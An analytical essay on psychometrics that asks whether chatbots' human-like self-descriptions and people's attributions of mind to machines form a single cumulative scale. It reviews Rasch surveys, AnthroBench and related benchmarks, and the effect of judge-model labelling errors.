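In cumulative models, a behaviour never becomes less likely as the respondent's level on the trait rises. In an *unfolding* model, the behaviour is most likely when the respondent's level matches the item's location, and less likely when the level is above or below it. Tay and Ng (2018), in *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, illustrate this with political moderates, who agree most strongly with moderate statements. People further to the left or right reject the same statements for opposite reasons.

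Disclaimers may follow this pattern, and so may hedged claims such as "I may feel something like curiosity". A plain tool would not produce that sentence, and a chatbot with a full human persona would say it was curious. The next table compares idealised patterns for four behaviours, ordered from the lowest location to the highest.

| Level of the reply | Cumulative pattern | Unfolding pattern |
|---|---|---|
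| Low | 1000 | 1000 |
| Fairly low | 1100 | 1100 |
| Fairly high | 1110 | 0110 |
| High | 1111 | 0011 |

The last three patterns in the unfolding column all total two, so you cannot tell a fairly low reply from a high one by its total.

Unfolding can also make one dimension look like two. Tay and Ng report a mathematical result showing that principal component analysis of such data produces a spurious second component. They apply it to the long dispute over whether happiness and sadness are opposites. People near the middle of the scale may describe themselves as both "slightly happy" and "slightly unhappy", which weakens the negative correlation between the two feelings and makes them seem separate. Human-like behaviours could appear to form separate dimensions for the same reason.

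Emotional items do not always show this pattern, however. Zampetakis, Lerakis and colleagues (2015), in *Using item response theory to investigate the structure of anticipated affect*, asked 1,624 students how they would expect to feel about starting a business, and a cumulative model fitted their answers better than an unfolding one. Both this study and Tay and Ng's argument concern people describing themselves. A chatbot's hedged claim may reflect its training more than a match between the statement and an inner state, so the shape of each curve has to be estimated from chatbot data.

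A researcher can look for that shape by plotting how often a behaviour occurs against the total on other behaviours that are known to keep rising. A cumulative item will climb or level off, while an unfolding item will climb and then drop. The sample has to extend well beyond the peak on both sides. Hedged claims, for example, might only rise in a study limited to cautious assistants and only fall in one limited to companion apps.

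## Survey evidence: human traits that people ascribe to machines

Ruijten, Haans, Ham and Midden (2019) tested directly whether human-like traits form a cumulative scale. They fitted the Rasch model to people's yes-or-no judgements about robots, so their data measure what people attribute to robots, not how robots behave. They concluded that anthropomorphism has a single dimension on which the traits keep the same order. Their results support a rough order for robots, but the order changed when people judged computers and algorithms, and most other surveys find two or more dimensions.

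### A Rasch scale for robots

Some earlier questionnaires on anthropomorphism covered a robot's appearance, and others covered its thoughts or emotions. Ruijten and colleagues proposed that all these traits belong on one scale. The latent variable is a person's general readiness to anthropomorphise, and an item's difficulty is how hard the trait is to ascribe to a robot. Anyone who ascribes a hard trait such as moral reasoning to a robot should therefore also ascribe an easier one such as sight. A short conference paper, *Introducing a Rasch-type anthropomorphism scale* (2014), had already reported such an order for robots.

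In the first study, 124 people read that a robot had eyes to perceive its environment, had arms and legs to move around in it, and was trying to solve a moral dilemma. They then answered yes or no to 37 statements about the robot. Avoiding objects was the easiest trait to ascribe and experiencing pain the hardest. According to the fitted model, a person with average readiness to ascribe such traits had about a 99 per cent chance of ascribing the first and a 1 per cent chance of ascribing the second. Traits that a separate group rated as more typical of humans were generally harder to ascribe (correlation of 0.60).

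The description implied some of the easy answers, since a robot with eyes, arms and legs can presumably see and walk, whatever the reader thinks of machines in general. Part of the order therefore comes from the description rather than from how people anthropomorphise.

In the second study, 131 people watched a video of one of two robots. One ran around and poured water into a cup, and the other appeared to get angry with someone who had left dirt on the floor. In the third study, 202 people played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide credits and the other accepts or refuses. The proposer was supposedly a human, a robot, a computer or an algorithm.

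| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 124 | 131 | 202 |
| Items | 37 | 25 | 19 |
| Items outside the fit limits | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Variance the Rasch model explains | 52.8% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Variance a further component would add | 6.8% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Size of that component, in items | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Size expected from random residuals, in items | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
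| Correlation of item difficulties with Study 1 | – | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The two rows on the size of the component are calculations from the published figures.

### The case for one dimension

Ruijten and colleagues base their argument for a single dimension mainly on explained variance. In Study 1, the Rasch model explained 52.8 per cent of the variance, almost exactly what it would explain if it fitted perfectly, and a further component would add only 6.8 per cent.

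The first figure is weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because the items differ so much in difficulty. Those differences alone would explain close to half of the variance even if every participant were equally ready to anthropomorphise and the answers were otherwise unrelated. They can also inflate Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility.

The 6.8 per cent is a share of all the variance, including the part that the item difficulties explain. It is about a seventh of the variance that the model leaves unexplained, or as much as five of the 37 items contribute. With a sample of this size, the largest component in random residuals would typically equal about 2.4 items. The comparison is rough because a few surprising answers to very easy or very hard items can inflate a component. But in Studies 1 and 3 the component is far enough above the random level to suggest that something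 besides people's general readiness to anthropomorphise links their answers about some traits.

The misfitting items are weaker evidence against the scale. In Study 1, all five failed only on outfit, a statistic that a few odd answers can distort, and two of them were the easiest and hardest items. Some later misfits were much larger. The upper limit for outfit was 1.5, but "see depth" scored 5.97 in Study 2 and "calculate" scored 5.59 in Study 3.

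A more serious problem is that the new scale did not agree closely with two established questionnaires in Study 2. The Godspeed questionnaire mostly covers appearance and movement, with pairs such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". A questionnaire by Adam Waytz and colleagues covers mental capacities such as intentions, free will and consciousness. If all human-like traits reflected one readiness to anthropomorphise, people should have ranked in much the same order on all three. The new scale correlated at only 0.22 with Godspeed and 0.46 with the Waytz questionnaire, or 0.30 and 0.59 after correction for measurement error.

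A defender of the single dimension could attribute part of the gap to wording. The new scale's statements were about "a robot" in general, and participants may have answered the other questionnaires with the robot in the video in mind. The same explanation also weakens another result in the study's favour, the correlation of 0.97 between the item difficulties for the two robots, because participants who were answering about robots in general would have given similar answers whichever video they saw.

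The scale distinguished between participants with a reliability of about 0.8 in the first two studies and 0.88 in the third. Unrelated answers could not produce such values, so the items have something in common, but several correlated dimensions could produce the same reliability.

### Where the order breaks down

Ruijten and colleagues tested the order by splitting the first sample in two ways and estimating the item difficulties separately in each half. When they split it by odd and even participant numbers, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the sample was large enough to estimate the difficulties well, but two random halves would agree even if the traits were unrelated.

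Splitting participants by high and low readiness to anthropomorphise is a better test, because curves that cross would change the order of traits between the groups. The two groups' estimates still had a correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that the same traits are easy or hard to ascribe in both groups, but much weaker evidence about the order of neighbouring traits. The correlation implies that a trait's two estimates typically differed by about 0.9 units, while neighbouring traits were on average only 0.24 units apart. Some of the difference between the two estimates is sampling error, but these data can't reliably establish the exact order of 37 traits.

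All three studies also listed the items alphabetically, so participants saw the traits in much the same sequence. Any effect of tiredness or of the previous question would therefore recur in each sample, which could make the traits' order on the scale look more stable than it is. Ruijten and colleagues recommend presenting the items in random order in future studies.

Ruijten and colleagues acknowledge that similar participants could also partly explain why the first two studies agreed so well. *Anthropomorphism Rasch*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, criticises the recruitment through personal contacts, the changing sets of items and the failure to describe how a study that people could take in Dutch or English was translated.

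The order changed in Study 3. "Walk" and "pick up objects" had been easier to ascribe to the robot in Study 1, while "calculate" and "understands language" were easier to ascribe in Study 3. Across the four kinds of player, people were consistently less likely to credit computers and algorithms with jumping, walking and picking things up. This is differential item functioning, because an algorithm can seem very human-like overall and still lack these physical abilities.

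The bodily items also affect the totals. Robots scored 0.90 units higher than algorithms on the full scale but only 0.49 higher without the three bodily items, although neither difference was statistically significant. The questionnaire would tend to make a chatbot look less human-like than a robot simply because a chatbot cannot perform physical actions such as jumping.

Ruijten and colleagues report that the expected order "was not supported when other agents than robots were evaluated". Yet they conclude in their general discussion that the order was similar across different types of agents. The first statement fits their data better. They suggest choosing items to suit the agent, which is sensible for comparing one robot with another. But if researchers leave out the items that break the order for each new kind of machine, they get a set of separate scales, which is not evidence for one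 order that covers them all.

### One, two or three dimensions of mind

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds have mostly found more than one dimension. The best-known result comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 online surveys. In each survey, people compared 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, a robot, a dead woman and God, on one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements. The capacities formed two dimensions, experience (such as hunger) and agency (such as planning).

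Some characters do not fit a cumulative order. People saw God as having much agency but little experience, and they see machines similarly. In a survey reported in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people credited every AI system with more agency but less experience than a human fetus. The AI systems break the cumulative order if agency is the harder trait to be credited with, and the fetus breaks it if experience is.

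But the two dimensions, experience and agency, overlap a good deal. In the 2007 data, the first component accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and the second for only 8. Gray and colleagues show in their supplement that hunger belongs almost entirely to experience and self-control almost entirely to agency, while consciousness is tied about equally to both.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, concluded from similar figures that there is only one dimension. Their student participants each rated at least 40 entities, from rocks and chairs to animals and adult humans. In each of four studies, one component explained 80 to 85 per cent of the variance. The two teams disagree less about the size of the main component than about whether the remaining variance should count as further dimensions.

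A single total score would hide the difference between a being that people hold responsible and one that they want to protect. In the 2007 surveys, judgements about which character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

The size of the main component also depends on the range of entities. A rock has none of the capacities and an adult human has all of them, so including both makes the ratings for every capacity rise and fall together. A survey about chatbots alone would lack those extremes. Tzelios and colleagues used only 11 different capacities across their four studies, and they accept that a longer list might have produced more dimensions.

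Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, objected to the design of the 2007 surveys. Each of those surveys covered only one capacity, so the data showed how people rank characters, but not which capacities they think go together. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each participant to rate a target on 40 capacities. In their first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. The ratings formed three groups:

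- *body*, such as hunger, pain and tiredness
- *heart*, such as embarrassment, guilt and pride
- *mind*, such as remembering, seeing and working towards a goal

The same three groups appeared in three further studies, one covering 21 entities. But when Weisman and colleagues used the older method of comparing characters, they reproduced the split between experience and agency, even with their own 40 capacities. Both structures are repeatable, so they are best read as answers to different questions.

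One result is particularly inconsistent with a cumulative scale, because items on such a scale should never be negatively related. In the first three studies, "doing computations" had a strong negative relationship with the body factor (−0.73 to −0.79), while hunger had a positive one of about 0.9. Participants who credited their target with hunger tended to deny that it could compute, probably because beetles get hungry and robots compute.

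The structure also depends on who answers and how researchers word the questions. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) found the two familiar factors in American and Canadian samples but three in Fiji, where the extra factor concerned social relationships. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) points out that people may perceive a mind in a machine without believing it has biological capacities such as hunger. Using less literal questions, the study found dimensions of emotion and intelligence.

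Chi, Chi and Gursoy (2024) developed a questionnaire that divides the perceived humanness of social robots into four dimensions: appearance, self-understanding, social intelligence and emotional capacity. According to Neuroscience News' *What Makes Robots Feel Human?*, they developed it through interviews, a focus group, and online and field studies with more than 1,000 participants. Similar wording within a dimension may account for some of the separation between dimensions. The HRI Scale Database's *Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism (SSRA)* lists the 20 items. All six on appearance concern how the robot looks or moves, often in nearly the same words, so people who agree that a robot "looks lifelike" will probably also agree that it "looks alive".

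### Surveys about chatbots

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on language models. In November 2024, 470 American adults with little technical knowledge rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Most first watched a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The ratings again formed three groups.

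| Capacities | Average rating | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 4.60 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as feeling happy | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The three factors do not rule out a cumulative scale. The averages differ so much that factor analysis could have separated the groups of items partly by difficulty, as principal component analysis did with van Schuur's perfect scale of political activities. Almost everyone gave the physiological items the lowest possible rating, which leaves little variation to analyse. The averages would fit either a rough cumulative scale, on which people attribute thought first, then feeling, then bodily states, or three unrelated dimensions.

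The companion video's effect is equally ambiguous. The video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each and left the physiological ones almost unchanged. A single latent variable would produce this pattern if the physiological items were so hard to endorse that the video barely affected them. But the video described language models as both intelligent and caring, so it could also have raised two separate dimensions. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to count how many people attributed feelings to the models without attributing thought.

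In other chatbot surveys, researchers chose the dimensions in advance. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports ratings of ChatGPT on 20 mental states that the researchers had chosen to represent either intelligence or experience. Such a list works well for comparing the two categories but poorly for discovering how many there are. Separate scores can still be useful if they predict different things. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a preregistered experiment in which different kinds of attribution to language models were related differently to trust in the models' advice.

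*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* applies four dimensions of the Godspeed questionnaire to language models. Godspeed was designed for robots, and one of its original anthropomorphism items, "moving rigidly" versus "moving elegantly", has no clear meaning for a text chatbot. Study 3 by Ruijten and colleagues showed that a structure found with robots needs retesting when the machine has no body.

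The groupings vary considerably, for example in where they place intentions. In the 2017 study of beetles and robots, "having intentions" was related to body, heart and mind. The questionnaire by Chi, Chi and Gursoy groups intentions with consciousness and free will, apart from emotions, while the survey by Chen and colleagues groups them with the emotional capacities. These surveys give no consistent evidence that people regard intentions as a separate step on the way to feelings, although Babel and colleagues treat agency as a level below selfhood. The groupings do not refute that order either, because items in the same group can still differ in difficulty.

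### Why attributions and outputs can differ

A scale built from the human traits that survey respondents ascribe to machines usually describes differences among the respondents. In Study 1 by Ruijten and colleagues, all 124 participants read the same description of a robot, so none of the variation between their answers came from the robot.

Suppose three people read the reply "I'm so glad you asked!"

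| | Intention | Emotion | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reply claims | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the first reader attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the second reader attributes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What the third reader attributes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readers' attributions form a perfect scale, but the reply contains a Guttman error if claimed intention is the easier item. Surveying more readers would add rows of attributions, but there would still be only one row of behaviour.

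Attributions can also change while a model's outputs stay the same, as they did after people watched the companion video. Of the 470 participants, 64 had never used ChatGPT and 369 had never heard of the companion app Replika. The participants' answers reflect general beliefs about AI at least as much as anything a chatbot had written to them.

The reasons people hesitate to ascribe a trait to a machine can differ from the reasons a machine rarely displays it. People hesitate to ascribe pain to a robot, perhaps because they know that it has no nervous system. Lacking a nervous system doesn't prevent a language model from producing "my back hurts" as easily as "I think so". How often it produces such statements depends on its training, its instructions and the topic of conversation. People readily ascribe calculation to a computer, but a chatbot can do arithmetic without making any claim about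 itself.

What a chatbot writes influences the traits people ascribe to it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found that people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Kang and Yun (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 people to judge 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The model seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less conscious in those that heavily emphasized knowledge, though this can make a reply more impressive. More frequent chatbot users also gave higher ratings overall, so the same passage can lead different people to different attributions.

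To connect the two structures, researchers need both scores for the behaviours in each reply and judgements from the people who read it. A user study like the one accompanying AnthroBench is therefore a useful addition to a benchmark.

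## Observational evidence: behaviours coded in chatbot conversations

Nobody appears to have published a Guttman, Mokken or item response analysis of human-like behaviours coded in chatbot conversations. The closest work is *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a validated set of eight items that language models applied to 838 conversations, but it measures sycophancy. Several large studies report how often human-like behaviours occur, and a few report which ones occur together. In these studies, the behaviours show a fairly stable frequency order and some tendency to increase together, but they also occur separately where a cumulative scale would require them to co-occur. Labelling errors make all these results harder to interpret.

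### How AnthroBench works

The benchmark by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to providing the data that a scaling test needs. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user |
| Internal states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Personhood | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
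| Embodiment | Having a body, moving, sensing |

Validation means treating the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate, and relatability means claiming to share them.

The researchers wrote 30 opening questions for each category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They adapted each question to eight situations, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout, which gave 960 openings. A language model then played the user in a five-turn conversation from each opening. The four models tested were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. Each produced 4,800 replies.

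Three judge models from different companies labelled the replies, one behaviour at a time. Each judge labelled each reply three times per behaviour, and its most frequent label was its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted for it. A simple pattern search, rather than the judges, counted first-person pronouns.

The result is a table of ones and zeros with 19,200 rows and 14 columns. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to calculate how often each behaviour occurs and which categories follow one another from turn to turn. They did not calculate how often each pair of behaviours occurs in the same reply or conversation, which a test for a cumulative scale would require.

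### A stable order of averages

The four models had similar profiles. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Human-like behaviour of all kinds was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the ranking of the categories by frequency depended on the simulated user. For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, relationship-building was the most common category, followed by internal states, personhood (excluding pronouns) and embodiment. The order stayed the same when they changed the model that played the user. For GPT-4o, it also stayed the same when the user sought emotional support or was sceptical and argumentative.

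This is good evidence of a frequency order, at least for two models, but not of a cumulative order.

The order also applies to categories, not single behaviours. Relationship-building may rank first partly because it includes four behaviours, while each of the other categories has three once pronouns are left out. The internal states category includes both agency and emotions, which Babel and colleagues place on different levels, so the order of the categories can't test their framework.

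Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the profiles are similar because companies train their models in similar ways, discouraging references to a family or childhood and encouraging friendliness. All four models were general-purpose assistants, so the data cannot show whether the order would hold for a companion app trained differently.

More recent models still do a lot of relationship-building. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied the AnthroBench definitions to eight models and to human supporters in an archive of emotional-support chats. All eight models showed more empathy and validation than the humans, but some showed less relatability. If these behaviours were simply added up, a chatbot could therefore score as more human-like than a human.

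### Why one behaviour follows another

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. Scoring only the first reply would therefore miss much of this behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to contain a human-like behaviour if the previous reply did. The effect was strongest for claims of internal states and embodiment, which were rarer.

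Three explanations fit this pattern:

- **A common cause.** The model adopts a human persona for the whole conversation, which makes every human-like behaviour more likely.
- **A trigger effect.** One claim leads to the next, as in a network model.
- **A shared context.** The user keeps asking personal questions, and the model keeps answering them.

Only the first explanation involves the kind of latent variable that a scale of human-likeness assumes. The third is especially plausible here because the simulated user had instructions to keep the conversation on its opening question. A user who asked about the model's childhood in the first turn would probably return to it in the second.

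Combining different settings has a similar effect. Suppose that a model claims an emotion in 40 per cent of its replies in friendship chats and 10 per cent in planning chats, and that within each chat every reply is independent of the one before. If the two kinds of chat are equally common, the model will claim an emotion in 34 per cent of the replies that follow such a claim and 22 per cent of the replies that don't. The first claim appears to make the second more likely, although it has no influence on it.

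One way to separate the explanations is to keep the user's latest message the same and change the earlier conversation, as Kwok and colleagues did with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In some conversations the simulated user had already shared painful personal matters, and in others mostly everyday facts. They compared the replies to the same message on 26 measures from AnthroBench and two other benchmarks. The earlier conversation made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14 per cent.

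After the user had opened up and then returned to everyday topics, 30 of the 38 initial differences were still detectable four turns later, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58 per cent of its original size. Earlier context therefore influences later replies even when the current message is the same. But that context included the model's own replies as well as the user's disclosures, so the experiment cannot separate a trigger effect from a shared context.

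### Whether people perceive the difference

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours affect users. They had 1,101 people each chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The instructions for one version allowed all the human-like behaviours, and those for the other prohibited them. Participants then rated the chatbot on four five-point scales, such as "machine-like" to "human-like".

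The average rating was 4.00 for the more human-like version and 3.25 for the other. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the more human-like version would give the higher rating about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Participants who used that version also described the chatbot in more human terms when writing in their own words.

The experiment shows that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. It provides little evidence on whether they form a scale, because the instructions switched all of them on or off at once. The same result could occur if the 14 behaviours were unrelated and only one of them affected users.

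The results differ when the behaviours are studied one at a time. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to show one behaviour, such as claiming emotions or validating the user. The 3,646 people in four countries who read the conversations rated chatbots with these companionship behaviours as slightly *less* human-like than chatbots without them. An earlier study of 628 Americans found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

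The two experiments may not contradict each other, because participants in the first had their own conversations, while those in the second read somebody else's. A single human-like behaviour can also seem out of place in an otherwise ordinary exchange, as in "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking". Claims of a relationship with the user were among the behaviours that made the chatbot seem less human-like, less likeable and less trustworthy to readers, yet a total score would count each claim as an extra point of human-likeness.

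### How well people agree on the labels

To check the judge models, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 37 people to label a sample of 924 exchanges, with three people labelling each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The table shows six of the 13 labelled behaviours.

| Behaviour | Agreement | Alpha | Second rater agrees that it is present |
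|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 70% |
| Having a body | 85% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 | 51% |
| Agency | 72% | 0.25 | 44% |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Explicit relationship with the user | 96% | 0.10 | 12% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a second rater would confirm a behaviour that the first had marked as present. The calculation assumes that people marked each behaviour as absent at least as often as present.

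Explicit references to a relationship have the highest agreement in the table but the lowest alpha. Nearly all the exchanges lacked such a reference, so annotators could agree 96 per cent of the time by marking it as absent. When one annotator saw a reference, another confirmed it only about one time in eight. For empathy, by contrast, annotators agreed only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins.

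All 13 values of alpha fall below 0.67, which the researchers describe as poor agreement. They point out that low values are common when people label subjective qualities, and that alpha is sensitive to very rare behaviours. Both points are fair, but neither makes the labels more accurate. Mistakes in labelling rare behaviours matter most in a test of a cumulative scale, because a single false label can create a Guttman error.

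The judge models' labels matched those of individual people about as often as people's labels matched each other. For eight of the 13 behaviours, the combined vote of the three judges had a precision above 0.85, measured against the majority of human raters. Precision is the share of labels that are correct, here averaged across "present" and "absent" labels and weighted by how common each is. References to a relationship scored 1.00, but this mostly reflects correct "absent" labels and is weak evidence that the few "present" labels are right.

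### How labelling errors distort a scale

Random labelling errors can make a perfect scale look much weaker. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 replies claim an emotion and 50 claim a past, and that every reply that claims a past also claims an emotion. The H coefficient is 1. If a judge model misses 20 per cent of the real claims of each kind, reports a claim in 2 per cent of the replies that lack it, and makes these errors independently, H falls to about 0.5.

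Although this judge would label emotions correctly in 94 per cent of replies and pasts in 97 per cent, its labels would contain about 24 Guttman errors, against 49 expected by chance, so H would fall from 1 to 0.50. About 16 of the 24 errors would come from plain replies that the judge wrongly labelled as containing a past.

The judge's errors lower H more when a behaviour is rarer. If only 10 replies claimed a past, the same judge would reduce H to 0.21, below Mokken's minimum of 0.3. A researcher would conclude that the two behaviours do not form a scale, even though the replies follow the order perfectly.

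A broad definition can have the same effect as an inaccurate judge. Karami and colleagues describe their coding as a generous interpretation of human-like responses, and they give a reply beginning "I see" as an example of embodiment. If coders count this everyday phrase as a claim to have a body, they will record embodiment in many replies that contain no claim to emotion.

Errors that affect several behaviours at once do the opposite and make unrelated behaviours appear to form a scale. Suppose that claimed emotions occur in 20 per cent of 1,000 replies and claimed pasts in 5 per cent, and that the two are unrelated, so H is 0. In 30 of the replies, a warm and chatty tone leads the judge to mark both as present, whatever the reply contains. H then rises to 0.36, enough for a weak scale. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements that should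 be separate.

AnthroBench partly protects against halo effects by having judges assess one behaviour at a time and instructing them to take each statement at face value. Taking the majority vote of three judges also removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but it doesn't remove an error if the same warm tone misleads all three.

Correct labels can also overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to human raters include the example of a speaker who remembers going to the park with their sisters for ice cream. This memory counts as personal history, personal relationships, physical movement and relatability, so the four labels violate local independence.

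When judge models label the data, a shared impression or overlapping definitions could raise H, and random mistakes could lower it. Before interpreting H with confidence, researchers would need to estimate each kind of error, for example by having several people label a large sample of the rare claims.

### Which behaviours occur together

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 1.1 million replies to questions from Reddit, using nine of the AnthroBench behaviours. The replies came from three fairly small open models (Llama, Gemma and Ministral). Most replies contained no human-like behaviour, and nearly all the differences between the models were in empathy, validation and expressed emotion.

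The models' ranking differed across those three behaviours. In answers to American questions about social relations, Ministral expressed emotions most often, but Gemma was the most empathetic and validating. If one latent variable explained all three behaviours, and each behaviour was related to it in the same way in every model, a model higher on that variable should generally show more of each. The reversal suggests either a second dimension or differential item functioning. Labelling may also have contributed to it. The researchers note that a judge model could label a stock phrase such as "I would be happy to try to help you" as human-like.

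Pawar and colleagues also found that empathy, validation and emotion were more common in replies written from the viewpoint of an insider, a member of the community the question was about. They warn that part of this link may come from the wording, since a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count as evidence of both empathy and an insider's viewpoint. The judges for both labels also used the same base model, so their errors may be related. The researchers recommend repeating the analysis with judges from a different model family and with first-person wording held constant. Both checks would be just as useful in a scaling study.

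Anthis and colleagues' conversations provide more direct evidence on whether the behaviours accumulate. A judge model checked each conversation for behaviours that the instructions had not requested. Unrequested validation appeared in 57 per cent of the conversations, while each of the other behaviours appeared unrequested in at most 14 per cent.

Eight of the behaviours are claims or opinions: a relationship with the user, relationships with other people, moral views, a past, emotions, desires, reasoning and physical actions. If these eight formed a perfect cumulative scale in any order, the easiest would be present whenever any of the other seven was. It would appear uninvited in about 40 per cent of conversations, even allowing for cases where the chatbot failed to produce the requested behaviour. In fact, none of the eight appeared uninvited in more than 14 per cent of conversations.

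This is strong evidence that a language model can produce these behaviours separately, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the model was told to concentrate on one behaviour and keep its messages very short. Validation may still be an easy item that occurs with most of the others, which would fit its high frequency in AnthroBench.

Chatbots can also combine disclaimers with human-like claims in emotional conversations. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 emotional messages based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship. It labelled behaviours that encourage a bond separately from those that maintain a boundary, since one reply can do both. When a user expressed gratitude and affection, Google's Gemma replied, "As an AI, I don't experience things the way humans do", then added that the message "really brightens my day". All four models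 encouraged a bond more often than they maintained a boundary.

*AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has "anthropomorphism" in its description but does not measure these behaviours. It scores how convincingly a model plays a human character, including whether it sends a follow-up message after a silence. A model that claims a childhood may be following the character's biography, and revealing that it is an AI counts as a failure. The models' ranking also depends on the setting. GPT-5.5 came second of seven in long conversations with a fictional character but sixth in chats about video games.

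The scoring rules would also distort a scaling analysis. If a conversation breaks a basic rule, for example by contradicting the character's biography, Liu and colleagues set all its other scores to zero. The scores would therefore rise and fall together to some extent even if the underlying skills were unrelated.

### A general component and a split

Among these studies, only *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) analyses dimensions. It tested how eight models respond as users grow attached to them. A language model played four users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Depending on the condition, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, relied on it for decisions, did all three, or did none. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as accepting human traits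 or encouraging dependence.

In a principal component analysis, all seven signals contributed to the first component in the same direction and by similar amounts, so conversations that scored high on one signal tended to score high on the others. The second component separated two signals, encouraging dependence and repeated reassurance, from a third, accepting human traits. This looks like a compromise between the two views, with one general tendency and at least two distinguishable parts.

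The general component may partly reflect differences between companies. The models' average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Combining models that differ this much can make the signals correlate, just as ratings in mind-perception surveys correlate when the surveys include both rocks and adult humans.

Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so if all the signals have the same sign on the first component, some must have opposite signs on the second. Only the grouping of the signals on the second component is informative, and even that may partly reflect differences in difficulty. All eight models scored higher on dependence than on accepting human traits, partly because the scoring rules gave ordinary empathy towards a distressed user a 1 instead of a 0 on the dependence signals.

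The results for the separate kinds of pressure are better evidence of distinct dimensions. When the user pushed in only one way, the matching score usually rose much more than the others. For example, treating the chatbot as a person mainly increased its acceptance of human traits. An increase in a single latent variable would have raised all the scores, unless the other behaviours were too difficult to elicit.

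But the size of these effects depended heavily on the judge. Singh and colleagues scored every conversation with both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Within a single model, however, their scores for individual conversations correlated at only 0.47 on average. Their scores also led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure raised the matching score.

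As judges, Claude gave 52 per cent of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9 per cent that score. If a researcher turned the scores into yes-or-no items by counting anything above 0 as present, 48 per cent of replies would pass with Claude and 91 per cent with GPT-5.2. A cumulative scale depends on how difficult each behaviour is, and two judges can disagree about that even when they agree on which chatbot is the most human-like.

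## Experimental evidence: changing one self-description and measuring the others

Coded conversations can show that behaviours occur together, but a human persona, a chain of claims or a user's personal questions could each explain why. Experiments can narrow down these explanations by changing one thing about a model and measuring all the behaviours before and after.

### What an intervention can show

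If one latent variable drives the behaviours, raising it should make all of them more common, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the earlier Rasch example, claimed intention and claimed emotion become much more common between level 0 and level 2, while first-person speech rises less because it is already common. The order of the three, from most to least common, stays the same.

Removing one behaviour is a stricter test of the scale's order. Suppose a developer trains a model never to claim intentions. If claiming emotion is a harder item than claiming intentions on a perfect cumulative scale, the model must stop claiming emotion too. Any reply that still claims emotion is a Guttman error.

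| Result | Perfect cumulative scale | One latent variable, loose order | Separate behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
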